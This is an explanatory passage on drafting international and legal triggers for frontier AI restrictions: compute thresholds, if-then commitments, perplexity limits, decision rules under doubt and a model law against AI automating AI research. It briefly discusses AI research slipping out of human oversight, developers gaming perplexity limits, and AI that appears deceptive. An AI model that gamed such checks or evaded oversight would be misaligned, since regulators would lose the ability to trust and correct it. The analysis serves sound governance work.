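These periods don't start and end at the same stage, and frightened governments might move faster. But the older treaties had an easier problem. A tonne of a given refrigerant does about as much damage to the ozone layer in one year as in another, so members tightened its limit because they had learned more or wanted faster progress. A training run of 10²⁴ operations produces a more capable model each year, so a limit on training compute would need revising even if nobody learned anything new about the danger.

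### A draft treaty that counts operations

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) to cause a catastrophe unless governments stop its development. Its full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

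The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold. It would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and other models that people already use without disaster. Scher and colleagues would accept many such false triggers because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

They considered waiting for a dangerous capability to appear, but they see no reliable way to predict when one will. Waiting would also require controls on how people run the finished model, which would take far more intrusive inspection. Counting operations suits governments that distrust each other, because advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies make. Inspectors can find and count chips much more easily than they can measure intelligence.

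The 16-chip limit shows how the parts depend on one another. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days and need almost five years to reach the ban. But if efficiency triples every year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after three years a run one twenty-seventh the size of the banned one would produce the same capability. The 16 unmonitored chips could finish it in 67 days.

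For this reason the draft also bans research that would make training more efficient or bring superintelligence closer. This ban is based on purpose, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would be harder to apply than the limit on operations. A paper on cheaper training for medical models, for example, might also help someone build a superintelligence. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The draft's supporters admit that such powers could help authoritarian governments, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

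The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and each could check the other independently. A small council should be able to change thresholds faster, but with two members it can also deadlock, as the missile treaty's commission did over lasers.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a shorter call for a red line, a limit that nobody may cross. The statement, which Scher and colleagues quote, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It sets no measurable limit. A red line that a large public can understand and sign will probably be too vague for an inspector to check, but its supporters can leave the numbers to a later treaty. Even the draft treaty, which begins with numerical limits, leaves the end of the ban to judgment.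 It suggests lifting restrictions once researchers have, among other things, a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments had issued joint statements on AI at earlier summits, and several new initiatives followed in autumn 2026. On September 21, a group of 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, according to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*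 (2026) reports. On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

| Text | What would set off action | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²² or 10²⁴ training operations | Monitoring, or a ban |
| Call for Control | "Capability thresholds", undefined | A new institution would convene governments |
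| Paris Call | Serious incidents and warning signs, but no set capability | Reports and alerts |
| UN framework | Not yet negotiated | Not yet negotiated, but with independent oversight |
| Manchester Compact | No threshold, only the principle that humans keep control | Disclosure of risks and independent checks |

Only the draft treaty contains a number. Among the diplomatic texts, the Call for Control comes closest, because it asks countries to explore an institution that could convene them when an AI crosses a threshold. Like Agreed Statement D, it would commit governments to little more than talking. An imprecise threshold is therefore easier to tolerate, because a false trigger would lead only to an unnecessary meeting. But somebody must still decide that an AI has crossed the threshold, and the text does not specify who.

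There are reasons the other texts start with principles. The Paris signatories want evaluation methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", and a fixed test would not keep pace. Guterres argues that countries first need a shared understanding of the risks and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the one-year deadline.

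Britain plans to add technical detail through proposed international standards, which its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But the institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Those limits make it hard to write a good technical trigger now.

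Violations of a principle are also much harder to see. Suppose AI agents run a company's research all week, and on Friday a manager reads a summary and approves the next week's plan. One government could call this human control, and another could call it the loss of control that the Manchester Compact is meant to prevent. Similarly, the developers that signed the Paris Call promise mechanisms for shutting down their models, but the text does not specify when they must use them. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacks teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

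None of these texts yet binds the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. Neither country signed the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries' support. In September, President Trump had top technology executives sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

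### Harder to see and easier to copy

AI inspectors would lack some advantages that inspectors had under older treaties. A satellite can photograph a radar, and a laboratory can identify a nerve agent from a small sample. A satellite image of a data centre may show its size and power supply, but not whether a model inside can design a virus. To find out, inspectors would have to run the model and get its best performance, which even its developer may not have managed. A finding that the model can't design a virus would therefore be much less certain than a laboratory's finding that a sample contains no A-234.

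It may be more practical to inspect the development process instead. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An audit could establish which tests a company ran and how many computing operations it used, but not that the tests were good enough.

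A finished model is also a file, and often a small enough one to copy easily. Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per parameter, takes up about 810 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors could watch members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy their declared stockpiles, but they cannot confirm that every copy of a file has been deleted. Knowledge of chemical weapons spreads too, and Mirzayanov later published the structures of Novichok agents. But making the poison from a formula still takes ingredients, equipment and skill, while anyone with a copy of a model needs only enough chips to run it. Listing a nerve agent two years after an attack can still help inspectors find the next laboratory, but if a trigger takes effect only after a dangerous model has leaked, they may have nothing left to control except the world's computers.

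## Ways to write a capability trigger, with a worked example

People who draft capability triggers disagree about how much to settle in advance. A drafter can name a test and a passing score, leave the decision to a panel, use an easy measurement to start a closer review, combine several indicators, or impose the duty on every developer that can't show its system is safe. Most provisions written so far mix these approaches.

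### Exact rules and broad standards

A law against driving faster than 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Legislators decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, case by case. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write but less to apply.

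A rule is therefore worth the effort when it will govern many similar cases. Suppose a good test for a dangerous capability costs $10 million to develop and $10,000 to run on each model, while a panel costs $1 million to set up and $500,000 per model. The test is cheaper overall only if it is used on at least 19 models, and it may be saturated by then. On these numbers a panel looks better, but it has the drawback that a developer planning an expensive model has to guess what the panel will decide.

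Supporters of exact rules mainly value them because companies can't argue with them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found them divided over red lines for automated AI research. One, who used to work at a leading AI company, called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A forecasting researcher replied, in effect, that it may be supervising the wrong thing: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Question writers run into this when they follow Metaculus' advice to break a vague theme into narrow questions, because each one may be easy to settle while together they miss the theme. (Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to how many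 researchers hold each view.)

Defenders of exact rules can answer that people can see and fix a flaw in a published number. A panel can make mistakes that are harder to see, but it can also respond to a kind of AI that no test anticipated, which is why another interviewee thought fixed red lines "too rigid for a technology that's changing this fast".

A common complaint is that two honest panels could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Publishing the reasons for each ruling helps, because later panels can use them as a guide, much as bettors used Christiano's clarifications before the 2025 olympiad. But if only a few models a year need a ruling, precedents will build up slowly.

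### If-then commitments and cheap first tests

Many company policies use if-then commitments, a form that Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and describes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. His example is the ability to talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

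People can agree on the commitment even if they disagree about how close the danger is, which is part of its appeal. Those who think the danger is remote expect to do little more than run some tests, while those who think it is near expect safeguards soon.

In the ideal test of Karnofsky's tripwire, testers would give determined novices basic equipment and the AI, then count how many built a working weapon, but nobody could run that experiment safely. Testers could have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a less dangerous microbe, but that is slow and expensive. Most instead ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these questions is much easier than advising a weapon-builder, so a model that fails probably lacks the dangerous capability, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance. If the model passes, testers need to examine it more closely.

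Suppose 5% of new models have the capability, and a cheap test flags 99% of those and 30% of the others, or about a third of all models. Roughly 15% of the flagged models have the capability, compared with about one in 1,300 of the rest, so evaluators can run the expensive tests mainly on the flagged models.

This stops working when harmless models also pass the first test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that companies justify releasing models partly by showing what the models can't do, and that few tests are still hard enough to show this. A regulator could then look for a harder first test, or review every leading model in full, which is affordable if there are only a dozen a year.

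Critics also doubt that anyone will stop when the condition is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes promises somebody might have made in 2020, such as to pause if AI appeared deceptive, and argues that AI has since met or nearly met such conditions without any pause. Nobody had made those promises, so this is weak evidence that real ones fail. Anthropic provided better evidence when it removed its threshold for entry-level research just as its models came near it.

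*There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* includes a similar objection to a proposed treaty based on if-then commitments, which is that the treaty means racing to the brink and hoping to stop. Karnofsky's answer would be to leave a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests suggest the capability is fairly near. The right size for the buffer depends on how fast AI is improving, which is hard to know in advance.

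### One number or several

A limit on pretraining loss would be a trigger based mainly on a single number, which OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) expresses as perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki suggests that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they have reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. He expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Developers could therefore measure exactly when a model reaches the limit without yet knowing which capability the limit stands for.

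Loss can miss differences in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

Comparing loss per token between companies requires care because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 units. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. According to Davidmanheim, defenders of the proposal quickly pointed out that such an adjustment isn't hard.

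Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, because it gives that text zero probability, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because they think it is harder to game than requiring each company to write a convincing argument for safety, and they expect people to improve it over time.

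A trigger is harder to cheat if it uses several indicators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The drafter must decide how many indicators are enough. The table assumes four, each with an 80% chance of detecting the capability when it is present and a 10% chance of a false alarm when it is absent.

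| The trigger applies if | Chance it applies when the capability is present | Chance it applies when the capability is absent |
|---|---|---|
| All four indicators are positive | 41% | 0.01% |
| At least two are positive | 97% | 5% |
| Any one is positive | 99.8% | 34% |

Requiring two indicators looks like an excellent compromise if the indicators err independently, as these figures assume. But if all four come from one company's records, a gap in the records could affect them all.

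### A duty that applies unless safety is shown

A drafter can also reverse the burden of proof, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did by requiring the company to show that a model was far from a threshold. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar approach to limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They note that the simplest robust definition would count all of a company's work. They exclude certain kinds, such as narrow safety research, but would drop some exclusions if these proved too hard to judge.

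Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume development after a pause, even if it is. A duty to show safety could then ban harmless systems indefinitely. Davidmanheim accepts a version of that result and would stop all training until developers have agreed on rules. For people who think the danger is smaller, the same argument is a reason to require proof of safety only for the most worrying uses.

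### When an undecided trigger amounts to a no

A platform can annul a doubtful forecasting question with little harm. But if a regulator can't decide whether a capability trigger applies, the developer can usually carry on as before. If the regulator investigates for four months, the developer can continue throughout, and if the regulator never reaches a conclusion, the effect is the same as a ruling in the developer's favour. The developer therefore has less reason to produce clear evidence.

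A trigger therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. Let p be the probability that the capability is present, given all the evidence. Let M be the cost of a missed trigger and F the cost of a false one, each compared with making the right decision. Applying the trigger has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the capability is absent. Not applying it has an expected cost of p × M. The trigger should apply when

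p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If M is nine times F, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A panel that is 85% sure the capability is absent gives it a 15% chance of being present, so it should still apply the trigger, even though it will be wrong in 17 out of 20 such cases.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to F, but people will disagree about that ratio, partly because a false trigger mostly harms the developer while a disaster mostly harms the public. Suppose M is nine times F but the developer counts only a tenth of M. Its threshold rises to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. A regulator who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a lost product is biased toward a threshold that is too low. It makes sense for a legislature to set the threshold before anyone knows which company it will affect.

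A more serious objection is that frequent false triggers would destroy support for the rule. One researcher told Field and colleagues that any fixed threshold could look "pretty silly" in hindsight. The formula can include this cost. Suppose F is $1 billion, M is $9 billion, and each false trigger also creates a 5% chance that lawmakers will repeal the rule, which would lead to $20 billion of later harm. The full cost of a false trigger is then 1 + 0.05 × 20, or $2 billion, and the threshold rises from 10% to 2/(2 + 9), or 18%. On these numbers, the objection justifies raising the threshold but not demanding proof. A disaster after a missed trigger could also discredit the rule, and including that cost would bring the threshold back down.

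Drafters can also match the response to the degree of doubt. If an unnecessary review costs $10 million and skipping a necessary one costs $990 million, a review is worthwhile whenever the probability that it is necessary exceeds 1%. Stopping a company's research costs far more than a review, so it should require a higher probability.

### A one-line trigger for automated AI research

Suppose a legislature is worried about AI that can automate AI research, and a drafter proposes this:

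> If an AI model scores at least 90% on PipelineBench, its developer may not use it for AI research until an outside reviewer has approved the safeguards.

PipelineBench is a fictional set of 200 research tasks. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls the restriction a freeze, and considers a cap on the share of computing a company may spend on making AI more capable about as good or slightly better. A cap requires no finding about any model's capability, but it requires a definition of which research counts.

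The proposal's condition would be easy to settle as a forecasting question, because anyone can look up the score, but as a trigger it can fail in all the ways that the fictional bookkeeping question could.

Leaked answers would make the trigger too loose, and errors in the answer key could make it too strict. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93%. The developer could also choose not to run the test, which would leave the model without a score.

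If the test's makers retire it, no new model can meet the condition, and the restriction never applies again. If they add harder tasks, a more capable model may score only 80% and fall outside the restriction. And if several models already score 95% by the time the rule takes effect, lawmakers will have to freeze research across the industry or admit that they never intended to enforce it.

### The draft, clause by clause

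The revision below keeps the freeze and replaces the condition.

> Clause 1 (purpose). These rules exist to prevent AI from taking over the development of more capable AI before people can oversee it. They apply when one AI system, or several working together, can take a line of AI research from choosing the question to producing the finished result without needing a human decision.

People inside the industry share this worry. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among its authors. Like the general ban on chemical weapons, a purpose clause can cover methods that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't give developers the certainty of a single number. They could also argue about the word "needing",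 for example if a manager approves every plan without reading it.

> Clause 2 (evidence). A review begins if a model passes the current research test, if AI leads every task in any line of the developer's research, or if the developer's rate of progress has risen by half within a year. The panel then considers all the evidence.

The condition about lines of research comes from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which recommends reporting how far AI has automated each type of task. Company-wide averages can hide a line of research that AI runs by itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. In a company with ten equal lines of research, the average would be 26% whether AI led 26% of the tasks in every line, or all the tasks in two lines and 7.5% in the other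 eight.

Because any one of the three conditions is enough, there will be many unnecessary reviews, and companies will have to keep detailed records. They will write those records themselves, so a dishonest company could describe an AI-led project as a collaboration.

> Clause 3 (number of tries). A system can do a task if it produces an acceptable result and identifies it as acceptable, for no more than a company would spend to have a person do the task. Testers must make a serious effort to get the system's best performance.

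*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends reporting the length of tasks AI can complete at different success rates, such as 50% and 80%. A low success rate can be enough in research, because researchers can discard failed experiments. Testing a system many times takes more computing than testing it once, but a company hoping for a breakthrough might still spend far more than the clause allows.

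> Clause 4 (unreleased models). These rules apply from a model's first use inside the company. The developer must notify the panel before using the model for research.

A law that applies only on public release would miss much of the danger, since a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The clause gives outsiders access to a company's most valuable secrets, which they might leak. It also depends on the company's honesty, because the panel can't review a model that neither the company nor an employee has reported.

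> Clause 5 (replacement of tests). If the research test closes, changes substantially or no longer distinguishes between leading models, the panel must choose a successor within 60 days. Until then, every leading model counts as having passed.

Metaculus similarly looks for a functional equivalent when a source disappears. In this trigger, the gap counts against the developer, but the consequence is fairly mild because a pass only starts a review. The panel could check that a new test is about as hard as the old one by putting both on a common scale, such as the one described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

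Unsolved research problems would make good test material because they have no answers to leak. But if a model fails to solve one, the problem may be too hard for anyone. The panel will have to keep paying for new tests, and a new one of the same difficulty may still measure a different skill.

> Clause 6 (resolver). A panel of five experts decides. A levy on all developers funds the panel. Members may not hold shares in a developer, bet on a ruling, or work for a developer during their term or for two years afterwards. They see all the evidence unredacted and publish their reasons.

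Larsen and colleagues would want a reasonable third party to judge compliance with a perplexity limit, and note that Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one. The ban on betting avoids the conflict of interest on Polymarket, where voters can hold positions in the markets they settle. These restrictions will exclude some of the people who know the subject best, and members may still have friends at the companies. Full access to the evidence won't always produce a clear answer. METR saw Anthropic's confidential evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

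> Clause 7 (deadline). Within 30 days of the start of a review, the panel must state the probability that the capability is present or will be within six months.

The six-month limit makes this more definite than Anthropic's "observe or expect" clause, which has no time limit. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a 30-day review will have to be less thorough. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers can get about 16% more from the same computing power after 30 days and 46% more after eleven weeks. The panel may have to rule on weak evidence, so it needs an instruction for that case.

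> Clause 8 (doubt). The freeze applies if the members' median probability is above 10%, or if the panel has not ruled by the deadline.

If the five members estimate 4%, 6%, 12%, 20% and 60%, the median is 12% and the freeze applies. Using the median stops one member with an extreme estimate from deciding the case alone. A developer also gains nothing by delivering its documents late. But many freezes will turn out to be unnecessary, and it will be hard to tell whether 12% was a reasonable estimate, so members who want a certain result can adjust their numbers to get it.

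> Clause 9 (appeal). The developer or any panel member may appeal to a court within 14 days. The court must rule within 60 days, and any freeze stays in force until it does.

Developers may appeal a freeze, and a panel member may appeal a decision not to impose one. If only developers could appeal, the court would correct false triggers but never missed ones. A harmless model could sit unused for more than two months during an appeal. Judges will probably be better at checking whether the panel followed its procedures than whether it understood the science, so the court will uphold some bad panel decisions.

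> Clause 10 (review). The panel reviews the tests and indicators every six months, and the legislature reviews the 10% threshold every two years. Stricter changes take effect immediately, and looser ones after a year.

The delay makes it harder to remove a threshold just as a company approaches it. But it could also let an overly strict rule do unnecessary damage for a year after everyone has recognised the mistake. Two years may be too long between reviews of the threshold. The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining that Cotra and Denain describe began in early 2026, so a legislature that had set the threshold in 2025 might not have reviewed it until 2027. No clause can stop a later legislature from repealing the whole law.

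This draft would have been severe if applied to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before would probably have been enough to start a review. Anthropic didn't think its newest model could replace all its researchers, but clause 1 requires AI to automate only one line of research. AI was already leading about a quarter of the company's work, so five experts would have found it hard to put the chance of that happening within six months below 10%. Anthropic would then have had to stop using its best models for research until its safeguards were approved, while competitors in countries without such a law carried on. Lawmakers who find that unacceptable could raise the 10% threshold or change the trigger to cover only the automation of several lines of research, but either change would lead to more missed triggers.
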